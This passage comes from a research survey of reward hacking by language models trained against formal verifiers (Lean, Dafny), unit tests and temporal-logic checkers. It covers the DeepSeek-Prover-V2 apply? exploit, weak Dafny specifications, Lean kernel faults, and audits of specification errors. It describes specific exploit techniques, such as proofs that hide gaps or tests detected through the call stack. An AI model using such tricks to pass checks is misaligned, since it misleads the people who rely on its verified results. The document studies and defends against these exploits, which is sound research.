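The surge was abrupt, which fits the Beam report's forecasting rule that a behaviour's growth depends on how common it already is. Under this rule, a trick that appears in one proof in a thousand spreads slowly at first and then fast. The team had also removed the KL penalty for technical reasons unrelated to exploitation. Keeping it might have slowed the surge, but the team did not test this.

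The repair was incomplete, since 203 (29%) of the repaired model's 702 apparent successes still failed the new check. The surge had begun around step 80, so the version from which training resumed may already have used some of the tricks, and 16 steps may have been too few to remove them. Training on hard problems could also have left the tricks in place. If the model finds no real proof of a theorem, every proof in the group earns zero under the new reward, and GRPO does not make the fake proofs less likely. Some of the 203 may have been sound, since a check that looks for forbidden constructs can reject a proof that contains one but does not depend on it.

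The team also trained the model to translate problems into Lean, a task for which no exact check exists. Two language models voted on whether each translation was faithful. The finished model could consult this check while it worked, and the team scored the results with the same check, so the scores would not reveal translations that passed because the judges were mistaken. With eight attempts per problem, the model scored between 97% and 100% on seven benchmarks. Before testing the model's proofs, the team replaced benchmark theorems it considered unfaithful with the model's own translations, so any mistranslation would have changed what the model had to prove.

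### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the fault in Lean 4.9.0

In April 2025, DeepSeek released two theorem-proving models, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe giving each proof a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. Early in training, they also penalised proofs that left out steps the model had planned. They tested the models with Lean 4.9.0, a version from summer 2024.

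The developers noticed an unusual result but took it for a success. On PutnamBench, a set of 658 formalised problems from a university mathematics competition, the large model solved 49 problems. The small model solved 13 others, raising the combined total to 62, in a mode where it writes the proof without reasoning first. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the small model solved 23 problems in this mode and only 11 when it reasoned first, while the large model solved 16 without reasoning. On all the other benchmarks, reasoning first helped and the larger model did better.

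Ren and colleagues found that many of the small model's proofs used Lean's functions for converting cardinal numbers, which measure the size of a set, into ordinary whole numbers. The large model's proofs did not use them. The paper presents this technique as a skill the small model discovered through reinforcement learning and prints two of the proofs as examples.

Readers outside DeepSeek found the problem within a day. In a discussion on the Lean community's forum (*DeepSeek-Prover V2*, Jiang, 2025), Wang Jingting pointed out that both printed proofs used the command `apply?` and otherwise proved almost nothing. This command searches Lean's library for a theorem that might help someone still writing a proof. If it finds no complete solution, it leaves a gap, just as `sorry` does. Pietro Monticone, another participant, ran both proofs in Lean 4.9.0 and confirmed that they were incomplete.

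Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, summarised what the community had worked out by 5 May. When a proof combined `apply?` with a particular kind of change in type level, Lean 4.9.0 failed to report the gap, record the theorem or send it to the kernel. DeepSeek's grading software evidently received no error or warning and counted the proof as verified. The functions whose use the developers had taken for a skill are one way to produce this change of level.

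The kernel never received a false proof, so Patrick Massot, who also took part in the discussion, objected to calling the fault a soundness bug. The case is consistent with Kleppmann's claim that an invalid proof has almost no chance of getting past the kernel. But the kernel offers no protection when it has not run and the reward depends on the absence of an error message. According to Rute, a standard command that lists the axioms behind a theorem would have exposed the fault, because Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist.

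#### Effect on the scores

Rute counted at least three false proofs among DeepSeek's, two for PutnamBench and one for miniF2F, a set of 488 mostly school-level competition problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives the same number. Monticone placed the miniF2F proof in the validation half of the set. If that is right, the model's main reported score, 88.9% on the test half, would not change. But the developers also trained on the validation problems, so the false proof may have been used as an example in later training.

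The effect on PutnamBench is harder to establish. DeepSeek had not published those proofs by early May, so outsiders could test only the two in the paper. Both were false, and Rute found it especially suspicious that the small model's other proofs often used the same technique. *LeanTree* (2025), which introduces a tool for proof search, suggests that the exploit may explain why the small model beat the large one on problems about cardinal numbers. Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, warned more broadly that the PutnamBench proofs might be nonsense (InfoQ, 2025), though only two of them were public at that point.

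The abstract of *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports that the large model solved 47 PutnamBench problems, not 49. The difference could come from proofs that failed a later check or from changes to the benchmark, which its maintainers continue to update. If all 13 of the small model's extra solutions were false, the large model's score would stay the same, but the combined total would fall from 62 to 49 and the claim of skill discovery would lose its evidence.

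*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* credits Ren and colleagues themselves with reporting the exploit. Their paper still described the pattern as a skill in April 2025, so they presumably corrected the account later.

#### How the exploit spread and why it persisted

The paper attributes the technique to reinforcement learning, but it could also have spread earlier. DeepSeek trained the non-reasoning mode by expert iteration, or repeated fine-tuning on accepted outputs, so a false proof that Lean accepts becomes a training example for the next model. The small model learned from this data before it went through reinforcement learning.

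Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained with reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward", which is a stronger claim than the case supports. Ren and colleagues did not see the pattern in the large model's proofs, even though that model trained on the same kind of reward. It may have produced the exploit too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

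The Lean developers fixed the fault, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues found in versions before 4.20.0, and *LeanTree* now bans `apply?` unless the user allows it. Neither change affects models that were already trained. In August 2026, *Reward-Oracle MCTS* reported that the small DeepSeek model still wrote PutnamBench proofs that compiled and did not contain the word `sorry`, but relied on the axiom that Lean inserts in place of a missing proof. The researchers discarded four such proofs at 32 attempts per problem and eight at 128. DeepSeek had credited the model with 9 to 15 solved problems at the same numbers of attempts.

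The researchers discarded more false proofs, 11 and 19, when a tree search directed the model's attempts. The search favoured branches in which more proofs compiled, so it could in principle have favoured branches with exploits. But the researchers do not attribute the higher counts to the search, and the comparison was not designed to test whether the search caused them.

### Weak specifications in Dafny training

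The exploitation in Tan's runs was different because the checker worked correctly but the specifications were weak. In the first run, Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming puzzles that other researchers had translated into Dafny, and used 265 more for validation. A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it only compiled. The reward was 0 if the program failed to compile, changed the specification or used a forbidden command.

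The run looked successful after about 200,000 calls to Dafny. The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430. It then fell to 0.539 by step 500, while the reward on the training tasks reached 0.752. Because the reward included partial credit, an average of 0.581 implies that Dafny verified between 53% and 58% of the programs.

Tan found the exploitation by reading individual programs, not from an anomaly in the reward curve. Tan read them because an average reward cannot distinguish real progress from other ways of scoring well. The only programs available were the model's answers to five validation tasks, saved at each checkpoint. These answers quickly became short and changed less and less between checkpoints.

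In the cowbell task, described in the first section, the model's program returned 0. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification defined a helper function that computed ab − a − b + 1 and required the program's result to equal the helper's value. The model's program called the helper.

The cowbell program is useless to a user, but the farm program returns the required area for every permitted input, which is enough for someone who wants only the area. Tan still counts the farm program as exploitation because the training was meant to teach the model to write algorithms, and this task let it earn the reward without writing one. Leaked answers of this kind resemble the labels in the train tasks of Helff and colleagues, which the model could also copy.

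Tan also defines a "hack rate", the share of verified programs that alter the specification or use a forbidden command. Neither the cowbell program nor the farm program is a hack by this measure, which detects attempts to change the task but not tasks that were too easy from the start.

The examples prove that some of the reward was undeserved, but five tasks are far too few to estimate how much came from weak specifications. If the five were a random sample and exactly two showed exploitation, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all validation tasks with exploitation would run from about 5% to 85%.

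#### Filtering the tasks

Tan changed the tasks to repair the reward. Claude Opus 4.5 scored all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark on how faithfully the specification matched the description, how much of the answer it leaked, and how difficult the task was. The filter kept the 1,149 tasks that had a good faithfulness score, at least some difficulty, and no more than slight leakage. Of the 677 tasks from the puzzle collection used for the first run, 196 (29%) passed, compared with 58% of the others. The filter also removed faithful tasks that were too easy, so these figures do not measure how many specifications were weak.

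The table compares the first run with two later runs on the filtered tasks. The first two rows give average reward per program, including partial credit. The last row gives the share of tasks for which Dafny verified a program within four attempts.

| Run | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, original tasks | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| 7B model, filtered tasks | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
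| 30B model, filtered tasks, up to four attempts | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

On the filtered tasks, the 7B model's reward peaked at step 120 and fell to 0.097 by step 150. Reward on the training tasks fell over the same period, from 0.197 to 0.090, so the model was not just memorising the training set. The final 0.097 is hard to interpret because the reward includes partial credit. On the first run's scale, a model would score about 0.097 if nearly all its programs compiled but Dafny verified none.

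Tan interprets the lower reward as a stricter and more informative signal. That is plausible, but the difference between 0.581 and 0.247 does not measure the exploitation in the first run, because the filtered tasks were also harder, came from more sources, and required a new answer format. Testing the first model's programs against stronger specifications for the same puzzles would have isolated the effect of the weak specifications.

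The filter also made learning more difficult, as Tan explains. GRPO needs groups with mixed results. If each of K programs verifies independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1-p^K-(1-p)^K$$

For groups of eight, this is more than 99% at p = 0.5 but only about 2% at p = 0.003. The partial credit for compiling adds some signal, but it rewards any program that compiles, even one that is far from verifying. Weak specifications had made the original tasks easier to exploit, but they had also provided many of the early successes the model could learn from.

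#### The reported rise from 9.7% to 31.1%

Tan states in the thesis's abstract that training with several attempts improved the verified pass rate on the filtered tasks from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two figures come from different models and different measures. The 9.7% is the final average reward of the 7B model, which had one attempt per task and earned partial credit for code that compiled. The 31.1% is the share of tasks that a 30B model solved within four attempts, with Dafny's error messages after each failure. Training raised the 30B model's share from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan acknowledges in the main text that the runs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of feedback.

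Part of the real improvement came from learning the answer format. At the start, about 70% of the 30B model's validation attempts were not valid JSON, the format the task required. By the end, only 1–2% were invalid. The model rarely used Dafny's feedback to repair a program. In a sample of 320 logged validation episodes, it solved 90 tasks, 87 of them on the first attempt.

In 293 of the 558 training episodes where the first attempt failed, the model's later answers shrank to empty or nearly empty programs. The reward may have encouraged this, because an empty program that compiles earns the same partial credit of 0.1 as a long program that lacks one loop invariant, and it is easier to write. But some of the empty answers did not compile, so partial credit cannot be the whole explanation.

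The 31.1% is still a pass rate on specifications that a language model judged good enough. The thesis does not separately measure how many of the verified programs match their descriptions. The filter probably made exploitation less common, but the size of the reduction is unknown.

### Testing specifications with trivial programs

The AlphaVerus filter discards any specification that a trivial program satisfies, so it does not rely on a language model to judge specifications. An equivalent filter for Dafny would very likely have removed the cowbell task, because one that returns 0 is among the first trivial programs to try. It might have missed the farm task unless the trivial programs included calls to helper functions.

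AlphaVerus also suggests that expert iteration alone could have spread DeepSeek's exploit, because `assume(false)` spread through its pool of examples without any weight updates. When the researchers blocked that statement, the model used other exploits. The LongCat run was already checking the theorem when exploits appeared in the rest of the file. A list of forbidden commands covers only the tricks that someone has thought of. The LongCat parser is broader because it compares the submitted file with the original problem, but it still depends on rules about which additions are acceptable.

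### Exploitation that nobody notices

These cases show that exploitation happens in practice, in models with 7 billion to 560 billion parameters and with both Lean and Dafny. They do not show how often it happens, because there is no count of comparable training runs, developers who look for exploitation and find none have little reason to publish the result, and other developers may never look.

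The chance of noticing depends strongly on how common an exploit is among accepted outputs. If a share p of them are exploits and a developer reads k at random, the chance of reading at least one exploit is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

About 71% of the exploiting LongCat model's proofs were false, so a sample of five would almost certainly have included at least one false proof. DeepSeek reported solving 222 of miniF2F's validation problems. If only one of those proofs was false, a sample of five would have had about a 2% chance of including it.

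Reading or rerunning outputs also helps only if the second check does not have the same fault as the first. On 1 May 2025, Auguste Poiroux ran all of DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs through Lean 4.9.0 and at first reported no problems, but Lean had again omitted the warning. Monticone then pointed to the proof that relied on `apply?`. A newer version of Lean showed a warning for that proof.

A surge in the pass rate can help reveal an exploit, but only some exploits cause one. LongCat's tricks worked on almost any theorem. DeepSeek's exploit apparently helped on a narrow class of problems and looked like a modest gain on a difficult benchmark. In the first Dafny run, reward rose as developers hope it will. Published cases probably overrepresent dramatic exploits, which are easy to notice, and more runs are likely affected than have been reported.

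The cases also provide little evidence about which training choices make exploitation more likely. The LongCat team and Tan both trained without a KL penalty, but neither ran the same training with one. DeepSeek's small model exploited a fault that its large model apparently did not, but the two models differed in their starting points and training data as well as in size. Only the LongCat comparison changes the reward while keeping the starting point fixed, and it covers a single model for about twenty steps.

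## Audits of how often checkers and specifications have gaps

Published training runs reveal only the gaps that a model exploited and a developer noticed. Auditors can look for gaps directly by attacking a checker, testing a specification or comparing a formal statement with the text it came from. The results depend heavily on what they audit. Few faults are known in Lean's kernel, while audits of formal statements and program specifications often find errors in 10% to 50% of them.

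### Lean's kernel and the software around it

People and models mostly write Lean proofs with tactics, commands that search for the detailed steps. Tactics are large programs, and users can add their own. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, because every tactic must produce a proof in Lean's core language and the kernel does nothing but check these proofs.

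As the LongCat and DeepSeek cases showed, the kernel protects a training run only if the right theorem reaches it. Many graders rely on a compile check, which looks at whether Lean processed the file without complaint. The manual's chapter on this subject, *Validating a Lean Proof*, sets out a series of stricter checks:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Compile the file | Catches an unfinished proof of the theorem itself and honest mistakes in tactics |
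| List the axioms behind the theorem | Catches a gap or an invented axiom anywhere in the results the theorem relies on |
| Replay the stored proofs through the kernel | Catches theorems that a program added to Lean's records without a kernel check |
| Run comparator, a separate tool | Catches altered statements and definitions, and proofs that attack the checking software |

One Lean command lists the axioms a proof depends on. An ordinary proof depends on at most three standard axioms, while an incomplete one also depends on `sorryAx`, which Lean inserts wherever a proof is missing.

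The manual recommends comparator for any proof that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, the person setting the task writes a trusted file with the theorem and no proof, and the solver submits a second file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, confirms that the theorem and every definition it uses match the trusted file, checks the axioms, and replays the proof through the kernel. LongCat's trick of redefining divisibility would fail at the matching step.

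Comparator can still accept a useless answer when the task leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. In an example from the documentation, a task asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the task's author expects "true" or "false". A solver can submit the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. SafeVerify also compares a submission with a target file. According to its Reservoir page, it does not check for keywords such as `implemented_by`, which substitutes other code for a function when the program runs.

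### What listing the axioms revealed

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, the August 2026 paper that found DeepSeek's small model still producing false proofs, shows how much a compile check can miss. The researchers listed the axioms that each compiled proof depended on, for three provers on four benchmarks, whether or not the proof resembled the known exploit.

The false proofs found in the audit would have changed the ranking of the models. With tree search and 128 attempts per PutnamBench problem, DeepSeek's model appeared to beat Goedel-Prover-V2-8B by 44 problems to 36. After the audit, it trailed 25 to 36.

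The audit found no such proofs from Goedel-Prover or from Kimina-Prover, the third model, and none from DeepSeek's model on the other three benchmarks. All three provers used the same software, including Lean 4.15.0, which predates the fix. Each could therefore have used the gap, but only DeepSeek's model had learned to. The researchers suspect that on the two physics benchmarks it did not know the formal library well enough to set up the exploit.

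An axiom list shows which axioms a proof depends on, but not whether the theorem is the intended one or whether the kernel has a fault.

### Faults found in 2026

In July 2026, people found two ways to get an invalid proof past Lean's kernel, although Kleppmann had thought it virtually impossible to sneak one past a proof checker. Patrick Hulin discovered the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of anything. According to the release notes, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was not affected.

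The second fault was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof contained no `sorry`. In an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers trace the fault to how the kernel handled a complicated kind of data type. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

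This fault also worked against comparator. Comparator can run nanoda, an independently written kernel, as a second check, and nanoda did not have the fault. But according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the fault in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda. The next version's notes, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, list one more soundness bug that affected comparator users and several that did not.

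Other faults lie outside the kernel. Lean's `native_decide` feature lets a proof run compiled code and accept the result as an axiom. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a function for cutting up strings that returned an empty string under its logical definition but the whole original string when compiled. This contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor displayed the usual marks of success, although the axiom list showed that the proof used compiled code. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise graders to forbid `native_decide` or restrict it carefully.

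The software that runs a verified program can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, reports that fuzzing a verified compression library (automatically feeding it many unusual inputs) exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime.

These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody knows how many faults remain. None of the reports describes a model finding a kernel fault during reinforcement learning, but people working with AI found both July faults and the string fault, so the necessary skill is within reach of current models. A kernel fault would also be an unusually valuable exploit, because a model could use it to prove every theorem in the training set.

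### Errors in formal statements

A perfect kernel would still accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models state the wrong theorem when they translate university-level mathematics into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced a compiling translation for 87.2% of 227 statements, but two language-model judges accepted only 57.7%. People then reviewed all the rejected translations and confirmed errors in 23.8% of the 227, or about 27% of those that compiled.

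Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, as the only grader, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 21% of its own translations when it had a single attempt and no tools. GPT-5.2 is weaker than the two models it graded, so the 83% figures are less certain than those that people checked.

Experts also make mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents 50 theorems from a leading journal that the researchers translated by hand and had reviewed. They then used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to search for errors and checked the results themselves. Eleven of the 50 translations (22%) contained mistakes. The paper also reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections by October 2026. One statement may need several corrections,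 so the share of statements with errors is not necessarily 14%.

Requiring a translation to compile can remove errors that the translation should preserve. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean so that students can check their reasoning. Experts judged the translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so that the matrix dimensions did not match. A faithful translation would not compile, so the system kept revising until it had removed the error the student needed to see.

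Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five standard theorem-proving benchmarks with programs that look for common hazards. One hazard is that in Lean, 2 − 3 and 2 / 0 both equal 0 for natural numbers, so a statement can look right but mean something else. The programs reported 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the benchmarks. Most are warnings, many concern copies of the same problems, and some are false alarms.

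For 398 findings, the programs also produced a proof or similar certificate that something was wrong. ProverBench accounts for 208 of these, including 199 for declared axioms, which a solver could cite instead of proving anything. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, had 141 certified findings across 5,560 problems, so at most 2.5% of its problems have one. Its full error rate could be higher, because a program cannot certify that a consistent, provable statement differs from the English.

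If a statement is impossible to prove, the model learns nothing from honest attempts at it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 statements with certified defects, and neither solved any. After corrections, one prover solved three and the other solved two. If a statement is too weak, the model earns reward for an easier task. For example, the formal version of number 124 in a list of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős was weaker than he had intended, which nobody noticed until Harmonic's Aristotle found a trivial proof.

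### Errors in program specifications

Benchmarks for verified programming supply specifications that researchers treat as correct, and four of these benchmarks have had some kind of audit. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) introduced one of the four and inspected a sample of programs that had passed verification. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) reviewed DafnySynthesis, an older set of expert-written specifications that another team had already examined. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kafle and colleagues, 2026) ran random tests on the specifications in two Lean benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) had three AI agents go through all of CLEVER.

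| Benchmark | Specifications with errors | Who judged, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Vericoding | About 9% too weak, another 15% badly translated | The creators, reading five successful outputs per language and data source |
| DafnySynthesis | 10%, and another 18% with errors or ambiguities | An earlier team, then Zeng and colleagues |
| VERINA | 16 of 189 (8.5%) | Random testing by Feng and colleagues |
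| CLEVER | 18 of 161 (11.2%) | The same random testing |
| CLEVER | 80 of 161 (49.7%) | AI agents used by Sosso and colleagues; CLEVER's authors accepted every finding |

The error rates from the two audits of CLEVER differ by a factor of more than four. Random testing mostly found postconditions that allowed too much (16 of its 18 cases). The agents read the English description, wrote their own specification, and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. When the proof failed, they had to explain why with an argument or a counterexample, which exposed many errors that random inputs had missed. The agents' 50% figure is persuasive because the people with most reason to dispute it agreed with each case.

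The Vericoding sample includes only tasks that a model had solved. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common in this sample than in the full benchmark. The solved tasks are the relevant ones for a training run, since they supply the reward. The Vericoding paper points out that a task with a faulty specification is still a valid task, only a different one. AlphaProof's developers made a similar argument about mistranslated problems.

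### Unit tests and the strength of the attacker

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines a similar question for unit tests. The audit, first released in June and revised in November, used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task includes the developers' fix and tests that a new fix has to pass. A language model was given the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, and proposed up to three patches intended to pass the tests without solving the problem.

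Rajan ran the patches and compared each passing patch with the official fix on 6 to 12 further inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the official fix on any of these inputs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. One patch applied its fix everywhere except inside two test functions, which it detected by inspecting the program's call stack.

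The tests were identical in both cases, so the rate describes the attacker as well as the tests. Suppose an attacker succeeds on task i with probability $q_i$ in one run. After k independent runs, the expected share of hackable tasks among N is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-q_i)^k\right]$$

A stronger attacker raises $q_i$, and a more persistent one raises k. Sonnet 5.5 broke 35 of the 49 tasks (71%) at least once across its three runs. If every task had been equally vulnerable, three runs would have broken about 92%, so some tasks must be much harder to exploit than others.

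The attacker's information also affects the result. When Rajan withheld the official fix, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%, partly because 31% of its passing "exploits" were the official fix. If a bug is small, repairing it may be the shortest way to pass the tests.

With unlimited attempts, the rate at which attackers find a wrong program that passes unit tests would approach 100%, because a program can always pass a finite set of tests by recognising them. No wrong program can satisfy a complete formal specification. For training, the useful figure is how often the model being trained would find an exploit. That model may be weaker than Rajan's attackers and usually cannot see the official fix, but it makes far more attempts, and training reinforces each exploit that succeeds.

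A patch that differs from the official fix is not always wrong. In only 8.2% of tasks did a Sonnet 4 patch pass while differing from the official fix on an input the bug report described. For Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 21.8%. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparable result for simple Python exercises, where only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed stricter ones were actually wrong.

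Rajan also examined data that developers had used to fine-tune an open coding agent. It consisted of thousands of recorded solutions, each kept because it passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of them, and 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the official fix on an input described in the bug report. A model reviewer judged 60 of the 169 (6.9% of all 873) to be wrong. With a second reviewer's verdicts, the estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked the verdicts. One wrong solution identified the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in a table. Another removed a security check that required an encrypted connection. Wrong solutions that passed the tests were therefore less common in this training data than a determined attacker could make them.

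### Remedies and their limits

A mutation test changes a statement slightly and observes what happens. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a function that moves a number x into the interval from `lo` to `hi`. One theorem says that if `lo` is at most `hi`, the result is at most `hi`. When the paper's tool drops the condition, it finds a counterexample with `lo` = 1, `hi` = 0 and x = 1, so the condition is necessary. In a second theorem, the original proof still works without the condition. The English version of that theorem does not mention the condition, so a reviewer would reject the formal version.

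On 1,527 labeled statements, 88% to 96% of those the tool flagged were unfaithful, but it flagged only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful ones. Most mistranslations are presumably consistent and need all their conditions, but differ from the intended statement. SpecRL's negative tests apply the same idea to programs and have the same limit, since they find only the weaknesses that someone thought to test.

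A related test looks for contradictory conditions, which make a theorem vacuous. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and checks whether the proof still compiles. The researchers added this test after a judge that translated a statement back into English approved it, even though its conditions could never all hold. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, lets the AI agents it tests submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy or conflicts with another. These methods find specifications that demand too much, but not ones that demand too little.

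Proving equivalence in both directions addresses that weakness. Zeng and colleagues first have Dafny verify that a program meets its specification, then have it prove that any result the specification allows is the one the program returns. For a method that should return the larger of a and b, the postcondition `max >= a` fails the second proof, because it also allows results that the method never returns. In the first section's notation, the two proofs together establish ⟦P⟧ = ⟦S⟧ on permitted inputs. Neither proof checks the program or specification against I, the intended behaviour, so a model that misreads the task can still pass by writing a program and a specification that match each other. A specification with the precondition `requires false` also seems able to pass, because it permits no inputs. The test also rejects good specifications that deliberately allow several answers.

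CLEVER instead requires a proof that a new specification is equivalent to a reference. Sosso and colleagues found that this test accepts a new specification when both it and the reference are impossible to satisfy. It also rejects reasonable alternatives. On the 80 tasks with a sound reference, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a defensible specification for 77 but could prove equivalence for only 61. The proofs often failed because the English description had more than one sensible reading.

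Automated repairs also need checking. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to block exploits also rejected the official fix, so they would have penalized correct work. A model judge classified 61 of the new tests as blocking their exploits in cases where running the tests could confirm it, and 30 of those classifications were wrong. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check the Lean statements of 92 problems for six kinds of error, it caught 91% of the errors, but about three-quarters of its warnings were false alarms.

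Human review remains the final check in most of these projects, although errors survived it in the *Annals* dataset, CLEVER and DafnySynthesis. A review also goes out of date when someone edits a definition that the statement uses, even though the statement's text stays the same. Che and colleagues' tool records the statement and definitions that each reviewer approved, and flags the statement for a new review when any of them changes. In 344 runs, an AI agent never got a change to a protected statement past the tool.

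Reviewers usually compare the formal statement with an English text, which can itself be incomplete. In seven of the 50 *Annals* papers, the published theorem was false as written because it omitted an assumption, in most cases one too obvious to mention. The AI audit could find these omissions because they made the theorems false. None of these methods can detect a missing requirement if the specification is consistent and satisfiable without it and no text or test records it.

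## Planners and robots trained on validators and model checkers

A planner or robot produces a sequence of actions, so its specification has to cover what may happen and when. Many of its rules are conditional, such as "if a pedestrian appears, stop". Such a rule can be satisfied vacuously, meaning that its condition never occurs. Engineers who build controllers from formal rules knew about this problem long before anyone trained a language model on a checker's verdicts.

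### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how events follow one another over an unlimited time. Its main operators are **G** ("always") and **F** ("eventually"). A typical rule for a system that receives requests is

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{request}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}\,\text{grant})$$

The rule holds if every request eventually gets a grant. It sets no deadline, so no finite recording can prove that the system broke it.

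Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits and measured quantities. If $d_t$ is a drone's distance from an obstacle in metres at second $t$, this formula requires the drone to stay at least two metres away for the first minute:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}(d_t\ge 2)$$

STL also has a numerical score, robustness, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. In this example, it is the smallest value of $d_t-2$ during the minute. A drone whose closest distance is five metres scores 3, and one whose closest distance is 1.5 metres scores −0.5. Researchers can train on the pass-or-fail result or on the score.

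### Vacuous satisfaction

The request rule also holds if nobody ever makes a request, even if the system cannot grant one. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) credits Beatty and Bryant with first formally defining this problem, in 1994. They called it antecedent failure, in which a rule of the form "always, p implies q" passes because p never occurs. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that runs AI agents, commercial model checkers now routinely test for such empty passes.

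An empty pass, in which a rule holds only because its condition never arises, usually indicates to an engineer that there is a mistake in the rule or in the model of the system. A trained controller can also use empty passes as a strategy, because its actions help determine whether the condition arises. For example, it can satisfy rules against running red lights and turning into the path of another car by keeping its car parked.

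*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a simple test for whether a recorded run satisfies a rule vacuously. If the rule is that every request is acknowledged within ten seconds, the test checks whether the run also satisfies "there is never a request". If it does, the run satisfied the rule only because it contained no requests. Researchers could use this test to count vacuous passes before and after training.

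Robustness scores can make the problem worse. Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, a system that controls robots with STL, list the standard definitions, including the one for a conditional rule:

$$\rho(\varphi_1\Rightarrow\varphi_2)=\max\big(-\rho(\varphi_1),\,\rho(\varphi_2)\big)$$

Suppose a robot must move no faster than 0.5 metres per second whenever it is within one metre of a person. At distance $d$ and speed $v$, it scores $\max(d-1,\ 0.5-v)$, and its score for the whole run is the lowest value it reaches. A robot that keeps to the speed limit while working beside someone scores at most 0.5, while one that never comes within six metres of anyone scores at least 5, however fast it moves. Both pass, so they get the same pass-or-fail reward, but training on the score favours the robot that stays away, even if its job is to hand people tools.

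### Controllers that make their surroundings break the rules

In reactive synthesis, an algorithm constructs a controller from a temporal-logic specification, without machine learning. The specification usually requires the controller to provide certain guarantees if its environment meets certain assumptions. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this with a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and who can therefore keep the promise by injuring a player.

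Their formal example assumes that the environment never stops making requests, and that after each request it waits for a grant before making another. The controller must guarantee that every request gets a grant at the next step. It can satisfy this specification by never granting anything. After the first request, the environment must then either make no more requests or make another before receiving a grant, and both violate an assumption.

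*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that satisfy a specification by making its assumptions fail. In its example, two robots share a maze of six cells. The controlled robot has to keep visiting two corners and may assume that the other robot will keep visiting the other two. The tool slugs produced a strategy that moves the controlled robot into one of the other robot's corners and keeps it there. The other robot can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption fails and the specification holds. No learning was involved, so the fault lies in the specification and not in how a neural network searches for rewards.

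Bloem and colleagues show the cause by scoring the four possible outcomes. The numbers only indicate an order of preference.

| Outcome | Standard synthesis | Cooperative scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and guarantees both hold | 1 | 1 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees hold | 1 | 0.75 |
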